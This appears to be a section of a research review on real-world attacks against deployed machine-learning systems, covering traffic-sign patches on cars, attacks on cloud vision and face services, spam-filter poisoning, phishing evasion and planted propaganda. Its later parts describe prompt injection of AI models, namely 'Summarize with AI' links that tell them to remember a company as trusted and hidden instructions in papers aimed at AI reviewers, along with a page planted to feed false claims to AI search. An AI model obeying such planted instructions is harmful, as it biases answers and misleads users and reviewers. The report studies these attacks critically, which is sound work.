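Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before using them for training. Graf and colleagues tested this on several kinds of poison. Rewriting removed the signal from documents designed to make a model produce gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted claims remained.

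## Researchers' tests on commercial products

Attacks that work well on research models often fail on commercial products. A product surrounds its model with other software, and attackers usually can't inspect either. That software can also make one kind of error much more likely than another. In cars that recognise traffic signs, for example, it is probably easier to make the car report a sign that isn't there than to hide a real one.

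### Hiding signs from four cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide road signs from four popular 2023 and 2024 car models. They chose three published attacks, RP₂, SIB and FTE, that had already transferred between research models outdoors. Each attack uses printed patterns stuck onto the sign.

The researchers prepared each of three attacks on two surrogate models and applied it to a STOP sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. One car recognised only STOP signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, which made five pairings of car and sign. The researchers drove past the sign three times for each of the 30 combinations of attack, surrogate and pairing. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

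| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Drives on which it hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 3 of 30 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 30 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 30 |
| All three | 51.6% | 6 of 90 (6.67%) |

The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, which involved the same car, it hid the STOP sign on all three drives. Every car recognised the unaltered signs every time, so the patterns almost certainly caused those six failures. Laboratory results poorly predicted which attack would work on the cars. FTE had the best record on research models but never hid a sign from a car. RP₂ hid the sign on all three drives in one combination, even though it had the worst record on research models.

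The gap between 51.6% and 6.67% is partly because earlier research mostly counted the share of video frames in which an attack worked, whereas the car test counted whole drives past the sign. Three drives are also too few to rule out an attack that works only some of the time. One that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing on all three, so some of the 28 combinations might work occasionally.

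Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is probably too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands. They list five candidate models but don't say which four they tested or which one was vulnerable. Withholding the names protects the manufacturers but prevents outsiders from checking whether a software update has fixed the weakness.

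### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

Three of the four cars stored a sign once they had recognised it. Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, took the sign away, and drove past the spot up to a minute later. The three cars responded every time as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from frame to frame, usually discards it within three seconds.

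If a car stores a sign after recognising it once, an attack that hides the sign has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it, while an attack that fakes a sign only has to work once.

Suppose a car has 20 chances to recognise a sign as it approaches, and that the chances are independent. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall with probability

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12,

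or 12%. A faking attack that works only 10% of the time at each moment succeeds with probability

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88,

or 88%. So the same design makes a car much less likely to miss a real sign and much more likely to display a false one.

#### The paper's own measures

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two measures that researchers can calculate without a car. Let *d* be the distance over which the system can recognise the sign, *v* the car's speed and *t* the time the system needs to store a sign. The car then has *d*/(*vt*) chances to store it. The researchers divide the distance into *n* stretches and measure *f*ᵢ, the share of frames in stretch *i* in which the attack works. The estimated success rates are

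SysHA = ∏ *f*ᵢ^(*d*/(*nvt*)) for hiding, and

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − *f*ᵢ)^(*d*/(*nvt*)) for faking,

where ∏ means multiplying over all the stretches.

A hiding attack can fail over a whole drive if it works poorly at some distances. In a white-box test, FTE hid a STOP sign in 47.5% of frames on average, but in only 3.1% of frames at 15 to 20 metres. Its estimated success rate for a whole drive (SysHA) was 5.2%. Per-frame and whole-drive success rates can also rank attacks differently. In the same setting, SIB's hiding attack worked in about three times as many frames as its faking attack, but the estimated success rate for a whole drive was 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for faking. On six models that the attacker had not used to prepare the patterns, the whole-drive estimates were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for faking.

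These percentages depend heavily on *t*, which is unknown. The parked-car test showed that one second is long enough to store a sign, but the minimum could be much shorter. At 30 mph, a car that can recognise a sign from 30 metres has about two chances to store it if *t* is one second and about 45 if *t* is a twentieth of a second. A hiding attack that works in 90% of frames would succeed on 79% of drives in the first case and 1% in the second. Wang and colleagues averaged over this range and over three speeds, so their figures are better for comparing attacks than for predicting what a particular car will do.

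The formulas also suggest the car test may have underestimated the danger at normal speeds. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. If *t* is half a second, a car at that speed has about 27 chances to store the sign over 30 metres, compared with four or five at 30 mph. The same 90% attack would then succeed on 6% of drives at 5 mph and 62% at 30 mph.

#### Where independence fails

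Multiplying the probabilities assumes that success at one moment is independent of success at the next. That is unrealistic, because the camera records the same sign in the same light and from almost the same angle a fraction of a second later. If each attack worked either at every moment of a drive or at none, the hiding attack in the 20-moment example would succeed 90% of the time and the faking attack 10%. The rates for a real car probably fall between these figures and the 12% and 88% calculated above.

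Wang and colleagues prove that faking is never harder than hiding when both attacks are equally likely to work in each stretch. Hiding has to work in every stretch, while faking has to work in at least one, so the result holds even if the stretches aren't independent. Independence affects only the size of faking's advantage.

However, memory can't fully explain the test results. The one car without it resisted every attack on the STOP sign, and the only car fooled by the attacks had it. The cars' models presumably differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer may have tuned its system to avoid false alarms. If a car needs strong evidence before it displays a STOP sign, a pattern that slightly weakens the evidence could be enough to keep the car from displaying it.

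### Faking a sign or changing its meaning

A later test of faked signs succeeded far more often. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or street art but that a sign recogniser classifies as a sign chosen by the attacker. They drove two commercial cars past the pictures ten times in each scenario. The cars displayed the attacker's sign, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" warning, on 97% of drives. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs.

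This is a directed error in a commercial product, and it fits the prediction that sign memory makes faking a sign easier. But the cars, signs and attack methods all differed from those in the hiding test, so memory may account for only part of the gap between 97% and 6.67%. Ma and colleagues tested only two cars and two types of sign, on a sunny afternoon, and did not disclose the brands.

In both tests, the researchers recorded what appeared on the car's display, so neither showed that a car would drive differently. A fake STOP sign made a vehicle stop only in a simulator, where it did so in all ten runs. A false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could cause a collision if the car braked automatically, but a driver who saw it on the dashboard might ignore it.

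#### The 2019 demonstration

In an earlier test, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, 2019) used altered speed limit signs to make a car report a different limit. About 40% of the signs they printed fooled the car on a test track. Those signs worked on almost every lap, at speeds between 30 and 70 km/h and in changing light.

But the researchers had screened the signs before printing any. They displayed about 1,500 altered signs on a television, photographed them from different angles and tested the photographs on a classifier they had not used to design the alterations. About 100 signs fooled it in more than 90% of the views where it recognised the unaltered sign, and the researchers printed some of these. The 40% figure therefore comes from their most promising signs, and most altered signs would probably do worse.

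The 40% figure also combines two different results. Sometimes the car reported the speed that the attacker had chosen, which is a directed error. At other times its sign-recognition system froze for about a minute, which Morgulis and colleagues also counted as a success. If the car ignored the sign, they counted the attack as a failure, because ignoring a tampered sign is a reasonable response, but this would have counted as a success in the test on four cars. We therefore can't compare 40% with 6.67% to tell whether cars became more secure between 2019 and 2024.

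Sign memory could help or hurt an attack that changes a speed limit. If the car keeps the first sign it recognises, the attack has to work from far away. If a later reading replaces an earlier one, the attack only has to work close up. Wang and colleagues did not test which the cars do.

#### The latest transfer results

Recent research still reports high transfer rates for traffic-sign attacks without testing them on cars. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, December 2025) describes a patterned ring that fits around the edge of a sign and leaves the number or symbol visible. In digital tests, attacks prepared on one research model fooled others up to 74.0% of the time. The researchers then printed examples that had transferred especially well. These fooled the model they were made for in 78.3% of photographs, and three other models in 43.3% to 51.7%.

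Those last figures are close to the 51.6% average from the older papers, so the ring could work just as poorly on real cars. The test conditions were also much easier than those of a car driving past a sign. Ji and colleagues printed the signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone from at most 1.5 metres away and cropped the photographs before giving them to the models. Even within that range, success fell as the distance grew.

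### Image-recognition services

Testing online image-recognition services costs researchers far less than testing cars. A customer sends a picture, and the service returns a list of labels with scores. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, tested services from Google, Amazon, Baidu and Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud company). They applied each of 180 combinations of surrogate model, training method and attack to 200 pictures of objects. They also used 200 photographs of people to attack gender classification on the three services that offered it.

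The researchers counted an object as misclassified if none of the labels that the service returned with sufficient confidence fitted it. They also recorded how often the service returned the same wrong label as the surrogate. The table shows averages for ResNet surrogates.

| Service | Object misclassified | Surrogate's wrong label returned | Men labelled female | Women labelled male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
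| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | Not offered | Not offered |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 11.7% | 6.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 4.9% | 8.2% |

Aliyun was among the hardest services to stop from returning the correct label, but among the easiest to make return a specific wrong one. Both are possible because a service can return the correct label and the wrong one together. A low misclassification rate is therefore weak evidence that a service resists attacks that aim for a specific wrong label.

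The last two columns show that Baidu's service mislabelled men more often than women, and Aliyun's did the reverse. An attack may therefore cause more errors for one group than another, and the group most affected may differ between products. But these rates include photographs that the service would have mislabelled without an attack, so we can't tell how much of the gap the attack caused. Mao and colleagues discourage ranking the services, because the results depend on which pictures they chose and which labels they judged equivalent.

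The two most successful attacks changed the picture in a single step. On average, they raised the misclassification rate by 7 or 8 percentage points compared with a universal pattern, while PGD raised it by almost nothing. One plausible reason is that PGD adapts its changes too closely to the surrogate. But another one-step attack, which adds random noise first, did no better than the universal pattern, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation.

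Other tests have reported far higher success. *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (Goodman, 2020) reports that one attack succeeded over 90% of the time on services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, with only two queries per picture. The averages in the table include many weak combinations of surrogate and attack, so someone who has found a good method can do much better than average. The services may also have changed between the two tests. Amazon says that its service keeps learning from new data, so test results can soon be out of date.

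Some researchers have also made a commercial service return a label they chose. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) shows altered pictures of a hamster and an arctic fox that Google's service labelled "corn", as the attacker intended. Neither animal resembles corn, so these errors aren't just confusions between similar classes. The two examples prove that such errors are possible but are too few to estimate how common they are.

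Product tests are often a small addition to a paper about a new attack. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) tested its method on Baidu's service with 60 pictures and reported a success rate at least 5% higher than that of rival methods. If the 5% means percentage points, the smallest lead was three pictures. The paper used two definitions of success: the correct label was no longer ranked first or, more strictly, was no longer in the top five.

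### Face comparison and the choice of threshold

A face-comparison service calculates how similar two photographs are and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold makes it harder to pass for someone else, which requires a high score, and easier to avoid recognition, which requires a low one. The threshold, like sign memory, is a design choice outside the model that affects which error an attacker can cause.

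*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) tested artificially generated faces on Amazon's face-comparison service. The attack had a high success rate at the default threshold of 0.8, but succeeded at most 13.70% of the time at 0.99, the threshold Amazon recommends for law enforcement. A success rate for this service is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold, and customers may not all use the recommended one.

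Some people have the opposite goal and alter their photographs so that face recognition can't identify them. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) evaluated tools for this purpose and found that they stopped Amazon's service from recognising someone in at most 74% of attempts. The tests on commercial services used between 99 and 300 samples each, so the 74% has a margin of error of roughly 5 to 9 percentage points.

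The researchers also couldn't determine the threshold at which the service would wrongly match 1% of pairs of different people, which is the usual basis for comparing systems. No pair of different people in their sample scored above 10, so many thresholds fit the data equally well, and they report a range of results instead. They could have examined a research model's scores in more detail, but a commercial service returns only what the company chooses to provide.

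### A planted page in live AI search

The experiments on planted claims described earlier mostly gave language models saved or altered search results. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested whether the public versions of ChatGPT and Google's AI search would pick up a false page without being given it. He published an article on his own website about an invented hot-dog-eating contest for technology journalists in South Dakota, and ranked himself first. In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he said both systems were repeating his claims as fact within 24 hours.

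The test's lack of a control group matters little, because the contest never took place and it is very unlikely that either system would have named Germain the winner without his page. The error was also the one his page was meant to produce. Unlike most laboratory experiments, the test required a real search system to find the page, which had little traffic and no special standing.

Germain's choice of subject made this much easier. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data show almost no searches for it. The subject was a data void, so his article had no honest pages to compete with. Someone promoting a hotel or a phone would usually have to outrank many existing reviews.

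He also published a page about traffic police who were supposedly famous for hula-hooping. While interviewing him, Scientific American's presenter searched Google for the subject and got an AI summary that described two of the invented officers as real. This is independent confirmation, but from only one search.

Another attempt, by Business Insider reporter Katie Notopoulos, failed. She published an article about a later contest in Paris that put her first, but the AI system she targeted still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because the BBC and several blogs had by then repeated his claim, even though the BBC article said it was false. Coverage that debunks a planted claim may therefore help keep it in AI answers. Such coverage also makes later tests harder to interpret, because the answer may no longer depend on the original page alone.

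Germain's test shows that a single page can change an answer, but it doesn't give a success rate. The interview doesn't include the number of times he asked each question or the versions of the models that answered. Google and OpenAI told him they already knew about the problem and were working on it, so the same page might not work now.

A test on a popular subject would be more informative but also more likely to mislead people. Germain decided against calling himself the best technology reporter because he thought that might be unethical. The problem is more serious for researchers who study hotel or medical recommendations, but they can avoid it by altering saved pages that the public never sees.

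## Recorded attempts by real attackers

Real attackers often try to manipulate deployed classifiers, and some succeed. Most of their recorded methods, such as blurring a logo or using hijacked accounts to report spam as legitimate mail, are simple and need few resources. Companies have also tried to bias AI assistants, but the records don't show whether this changed the answers users got.

### Padding spam with innocent words

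Attacks on spam filters have the longest record. A Bayesian filter learns from a user's sorted mail how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate messages, then combines the evidence from all the words in a new message. The word "Viagra" raises the filter's estimate that a message is spam, while a colleague's name lowers it. Spammers can therefore try to get an advertisement past the filter by adding words that are common in legitimate mail.

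In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) describes testing this idea twice in 2004 on POPFile, a filter he had developed. In the first test, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the second, each message contained a hidden image that let the sender know if it had arrived. He used this feedback to train a second filter, and after 10,000 messages to one person he had a small set of words that could get spam past that person's filter. The method was impractical because a spammer with a million addresses would need ten billion test messages, and an email program that doesn't load remote images cuts off the feedback.

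Spammers often padded their messages with random words to get past filters. Graham-Cumming (2003) includes the trick in a catalogue of spammers' methods, and *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) calls random dictionary words the most common attack on Bayesian filters. The 2006 paper also explains that the padding backfires because most dictionary words are rare in ordinary mail. The filter has mainly seen them in earlier spam that was padded the same way, so they make a message look more like spam.

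Guillion and Graham-Cumming found a better attack, which exploited the fact that POPFile counted every repetition of a word. They added the word "one" 1,000 times to a genuine spam message. POPFile considered "one" only slightly more typical of legitimate mail (53.6% against 46.4%), but the repetitions multiplied the odds in favour of legitimate mail by

(0.5356 / 0.4644)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁶².

The change moved POPFile from odds of about 5,800 to 1 that the message was spam to odds of more than 10⁵⁸ to 1 that it was legitimate. In the data examined from long-time users, between 50% and 80% of the most common English words also counted toward a message being legitimate. But this was a demonstration by the filter's own developer, and limiting how often one word counts would stop the attack.

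A contributor to *spam classification breaker*, an online discussion of these filters, had seen another effective trick in real spam. Spammers replied to a person's message on a public mailing list and quoted it in full. The quoted text is full of words that the person's filter associates with legitimate mail. The contributor had seen this only very rarely, and thought it cost much more than sending one email to millions of addresses.

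Word-stuffing can also poison a filter. When users mark a padded message as spam, the filter learns to associate its innocent words with spam. Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent three messages that repeated "thanks", "next" and "end", then marked them as spam. POPFile then classified a short, friendly email containing those words as spam, though it had previously accepted it. In laboratory tests, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made another filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages, and could also block particular emails (*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*). Spammers earn nothing directly when other people lose mail, so this attack better suits a competitor or someone with a grudge.

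### Voting spam out of the spam folder

Large webmail providers also train their spam filters on users' reports, which gives spammers a more direct way to poison the filters. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes spammers who used bots to control many hijacked webmail accounts, both to send spam and to vote "not spam" on spam the accounts received. Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, reports that advanced spam groups used the same tactic against Google's spam classifier, marking large amounts of spam as "not spam" to shift its decision boundary.

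Both cases are attempts at directed error. The attack is attractive because most people never report anything. Suppose a spam campaign reaches 10,000 real users and 1% of them report it. If every vote counts equally, 100 hijacked accounts can cancel those reports. A provider can reduce the effect by giving less weight to accounts that vote differently from everyone else, but the spammer can then make the accounts behave more normally.

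Neither account shows how much extra spam reached inboxes. Kaspersky's researchers describe what the groups tried to do. Google would have to compare its filter's decisions with and without the false votes to measure the effect.

### Phishing pages that confuse detectors

A phishing page imitates a company's website to steal passwords or card numbers. Many detectors look for a familiar logo or layout on a web address that doesn't belong to the company. The attacker therefore wants a page that still fools people but that the detector doesn't recognize as an imitation.

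In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the records of a commercial phishing detector for attempts to evade it. In July 2022, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of web pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain, so human analysts had to check them. The researchers went through 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be deliberate evasions, or about 2%. Most of the rest were unlike anything in the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

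The attackers changed the style of the company's name on 25 of the 100 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the logo on 13. They used several tricks on some pages. Many of these tricks stop software from reading text in a picture, and phishers have used them for decades.

The detector sent over 9,000 pages to human analysts, and only 100 of the 4,600 inspected looked like evasions. Retellings have inflated this result. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes it as over 9,000 phishing sites that evaded the detector.

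#### Do the altered pages still fool people?

A phishing page that gets past a detector must still fool its visitors. Yuan and colleagues tested whether people notice such pages in a study of 470 people in the United States. Half saw ordinary phishing pages mixed with legitimate ones. The other half saw legitimate pages, real evasive pages from the set of 100, and pages the researchers had altered to fool their own detector.

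| Phishing page | Share of viewings in which people recognised it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Real evasive page | 63% |
| Altered in the laboratory with spelling mistakes | 85% |
| Altered in the laboratory in three other ways | 50–56% |

The real evasive pages fooled people less often than ordinary ones did, 37% of the time compared with 49%. An evasive page still fools more people overall if it reaches at least a third more people than an ordinary one would, which is likely if the detector blocks most ordinary pages.

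The participants knew they were looking for phishing, so people going about their day would probably catch less of it. The real evasive pages also imitated only eight of the 15 brands, so the difference in brands may explain part of the gap. Even so, the study is unusually good evidence about what happens after a real attack gets past a model.

Simple tricks still work against newer detectors. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) reports that removing the logo defeats detectors that depend on it, based on a manual analysis of 6,000 failures. In tests for *TraceScope* (2026), two such detectors caught between about 0% and 12% of phishing pages without a familiar logo. TraceScope, which also examines how a page behaves, caught 56%. *TraceScope* also reports scams hosted on Google Forms, where the web address has a good reputation.

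In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied ten months of phishing messages that had evaded all the security software in place at five companies. The researchers knew about these messages because the recipients had recognised and reported them.

### Why attackers rarely need gradients

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers choose the easiest method that works, which is rarely the gradient-based kind that dominates research. Besides studying the phishing pages, they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

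They also describe how Facebook fights spam, which shows why textbook attacks are hard to carry out. Its defences form four layers:

1. The first looks for automated activity, which blocks attackers who send thousands of test queries.
2. The second looks for fake or stolen accounts.
3. The third looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting too quickly.
4. Only the last examines the content itself, with the kind of model that researchers usually attack.

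An attacker whose post disappears typically can't tell which layer caught it. The response can also come late, or differ between two identical posts. The attacker therefore learns little from it, whereas most black-box attacks in research depend on clear and immediate responses.

Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said in 2022 that building a tool to produce many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable mark is more expensive than computing an adversarial example. He also asked why Sophos should prioritise adversarial examples when many more common attacks already get past detection. AI systems that write software have become much better since then, so building such a tool may now cost less, which would weaken his argument somewhat.

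A 2021 competition shows that the number of queries, the usual measure of how much effort an attack takes, can mislead. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would accept them, and four teams succeeded completely. The winners used 320 queries and the fourth-placed team used 9,982. But the winners' attack took two experts until the last day of the six-week contest, while the fourth team had probably automated most of its work. A real phisher might well prefer the attack with more queries and less labour.

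Research has concentrated on other problems. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 63% tested images, and only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five ran experiments on a real system.

Attackers who can break into a computer have even less need for adversarial examples. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, argue that conventional hacking is often more practical for attacking an AI system. They cite more than 100 malicious models found on the sharing site Hugging Face in early 2024. These models were dangerous because opening the file could run the attacker's code, so they provide little evidence about biased outputs.

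#### How strong the evidence is

The phishing study can't rule out gradient-based attacks, because nobody can tell from a finished page how the attacker made it. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented their work in 2023, they addressed whether real attackers compute gradients by saying "We cannot prove it (yet)". The sample also contains only pages that the detector couldn't classify with confidence, so the analysts would never have seen the most successful attacks, which the detector confidently accepted.

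Later papers add less evidence than they seem to. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), a survey of attacks and their real-world occurrences, also found limited evidence of real cases. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this rather than reporting a new search.

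Surveys of practitioners don't settle the matter either, because they were mostly about awareness and priorities. Kumar and colleagues questioned 28 organisations in 2020, and Yuan and colleagues note that only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. In a 2022 survey, 28.7% of practitioners reported such knowledge. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners that year about defending against these attacks, and the general response was "Why do so?" This could mean attacks are rare, or that most of these people wouldn't recognise one.

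The argument based on effort is stronger than the one based on the lack of recorded cases. If a blurred logo is enough, a phisher has no reason to compute a perturbation. That reasoning applies less well to an attacker who has one valuable target and plenty of time, or whose target has already blocked the simple tricks.

### Links that tell an assistant what to remember

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot can store notes about a user and draw on them in later conversations. Many also accept links that open them with a prompt already filled in. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were combining these features to promote themselves. When a visitor clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website, the prompt requests a summary but also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The stored note could bias the assistant's answers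 long afterward.

Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were instructions for the assistant to store complete advertising copy. Much of this activity may come from a few ready-made tools, including a free software package for adding such buttons to a website.

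These prompts have an advantage over instructions hidden on web pages, because the assistant receives the pre-filled text as though the user had typed it, and it is supposed to do what the user asks. It is therefore little reassurance here that recent models almost never followed the hidden instructions in experiments. However, users can see the full prompt before or after clicking, and can delete the stored note if they know where to look.

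Microsoft counted attempts and didn't measure whether anyone received a different answer. For an attempt to change an answer, someone has to click the link, the assistant has to store the note, and the note has to affect a later recommendation. Microsoft gave no figures for any of these steps. It said only that effectiveness varied by platform and over time, and that in multiple cases behaviour reported earlier in Copilot no longer occurred. The report's most alarming stories, such as one about a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier, are invented examples.

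The count is also hard to turn into a rate, because Microsoft didn't report how many links it examined or how many people received the 50 prompts. It looked only at email, so it would have missed a button on a website unless somebody had emailed the link. A scan of the whole web would find more attempts, but it still wouldn't show whether they worked. One popular plugin could put the same prompt on thousands of pages, so the number of pages would be a poor measure of how many companies were trying to influence assistants.

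Some accounts have overstated the finding. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary that gives the number of companies as over 50, which appears to be the number of prompts. The entry also classes the case as one in which harm has already occurred, partly because Microsoft had tracked actual attempts, but an attempt to influence an assistant can fail.

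Microsoft's logs could provide some of the missing evidence. In another post about assistant memory, Microsoft says that the business version of Copilot checks new notes for malicious content and records each change to its memory in a log that administrators can inspect. Such a log could show how often a promotional note was stored. Microsoft could then test whether the note changed the assistant's answers by asking the same questions with and without it. The post describes a hypothetical attack based on cases that security researchers had reported, so it isn't further evidence of real attackers.

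### Hidden instructions in research papers

In mid-2025, readers discovered that some authors had hidden instructions in their papers to make AI reviewers write favourable reviews. Wang and colleagues recount the episode in *When AI reviews science*. Several of the papers were preprints, which authors post publicly without waiting for peer review, and some were due to be withdrawn.

The hidden instructions matter only if a reviewer gives the paper to a language model, which is fairly likely. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis that estimated language models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews from several major AI conferences. This is a share of the text, not of the reviewers, so we can't infer from it how many reviewers uploaded a whole paper. A reviewer who uses a chatbot only to polish a finished review wouldn't expose it to the hidden instructions.

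ICML banned reviewers from using language models in 2025, though on grounds of confidentiality, while AAAI 2026 added one AI review to two human reviews in its first round. An official AI review makes a hidden instruction more likely to reach a model, but it also lets the organisers search every file for hidden text first.

The discovery proves that authors tried to manipulate reviews, but it doesn't show that any paper received a higher score or was accepted as a result. Laboratory results can't settle the question, because the same instruction raised most of the low scores given by one model but few of those given by another. To measure the effect, investigators would need to know which model each reviewer used and what it would have written about a copy of the paper without the instruction.

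### Poisoning as protest

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes an online movement that wants to make AI models worse. Its members discuss flooding the web with misleading or corrupted material in the hope that future models will train on it. Many are angry that companies use creative work without permission. Artists have also adopted Nightshade, a tool that alters a picture before they post it so that it looks almost the same to a person but is harder for a model to learn from.

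There is little evidence that these attempts have affected commercial models. TechRadar gives no example of a commercial model that became worse, and notes that companies filter and review their data before training. It doesn't report a test of how well those filters work, so its view that commercial systems are hard to poison is plausible but not backed by measurements.

The experiments on poisoned language models suggest that the movement's broadest aim, making models less reliable in general, is the hardest to achieve. A few hundred documents were enough to teach a model a chosen response to a rare phrase, but posts meant to reduce its general reliability have to counteract everything else it learns. Unrelated nonsense posts also push the model in different directions and partly cancel out. A coordinated group that repeated one false claim about an obscure subject would have a better chance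 of affecting the model, though this would do little to discourage companies from collecting data.

Even a successful protest would be hard to recognise. Chatbots make mistakes without any poisoning, and outsiders usually can't inspect the training data. An artist who sees a model draw a distorted hand can't tell whether altered pictures caused it.

### What gets noticed and who reports it

Records of attacks overrepresent crude methods because they are easier to spot. Suppose attackers make 1,000 crude attempts and 50 sophisticated ones, and investigators notice 20% of the crude attempts but only 1% of the sophisticated ones. On average, they would find 200 crude attempts and 0.5 sophisticated ones, a ratio of 400 to 1 when the true ratio is 20 to 1.

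Most of the evidence here covers only attacks that someone noticed. The phishing emails at the five companies are known because recipients reported them, so messages that fooled everyone are missing. Microsoft recommends finding promotional prompts by searching for words such as "remember" and "trusted", which a company could avoid using. A poisoned model that works normally except on one subject may never attract suspicion.

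When Graham-Cumming reviewed the argument over spam poisoning in 2006, he noticed that people's opinions matched what they sold. Postini and Cloudmark, whose products didn't use Bayesian filtering, claimed that poisoning worked, while Process Software, whose product did, claimed that it had little effect. His own tests didn't fully support either side. He concluded that poisoning was real but either impractical or possible to defend against. In one of his attacks, a spammer would have needed to send 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spam messages delivered.

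Microsoft sells security software, which gives it a reason to emphasize the threat, and its report on promotional prompts includes searches that customers can run with that software. It also sells Copilot, which gives it a reason to say that its protections work. These interests don't make its count of 50 prompts wrong, and anyone with access to similar email data could check it. But its claims about how widespread the practice is and how well Copilot resists it need independent tests.

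## Audits of chatbots for planted propaganda

Chatbots often cite Russian state sources and sometimes repeat false claims as fact, but no audit has shown that planted material caused the bias in their answers. Published rates range from 5% to about 70% of answers, mostly because the auditors asked different questions and counted different things. The largest audit suggests that how assistants search in Russian matters more than any covert campaign.

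### The Pravda network

Much of the concern began with the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in its audit *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that the network began in April 2022, targets 49 countries and published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads these articles. One of the English-language sites had 955 visitors a month, and the network's accounts on X had an average of 23 followers.

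In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, suggested that the sites were intended for machines. It used the term "LLM grooming" for publishing false stories in bulk so that large language models will repeat them. The stories could reach a model through training or retrieval. In *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, the group recalls that the sites were so awkward for people to use that automated collection seemed to be their main purpose.

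Low readership is weak evidence of that purpose, because automatic republishing takes little effort and a campaign that simply failed to attract readers would look the same. More suggestive evidence comes from a January 2025 talk in Moscow, where John Mark Dougan, an American who makes pro-Russian propaganda, told officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The Pravda network has spread some of his stories, but NewsGuard doesn't report that he runs it.

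### Two audits of the network's claims

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. For each claim, it wrote an innocent question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a "malign" prompt meant to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% did neither. Fifty-six answers (12%) linked to Pravda articles containing false claims.

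The 33.6% is hard to interpret because NewsGuard didn't publish separate results for the three kinds of prompt. It represents 151 answers, and 150 of the prompts were malign, so most of the misinformation could have come from prompts that asked for it. Some of it came in response to questions that didn't. Six chatbots accepted the false premise of "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and four repeated a false story when asked whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump.

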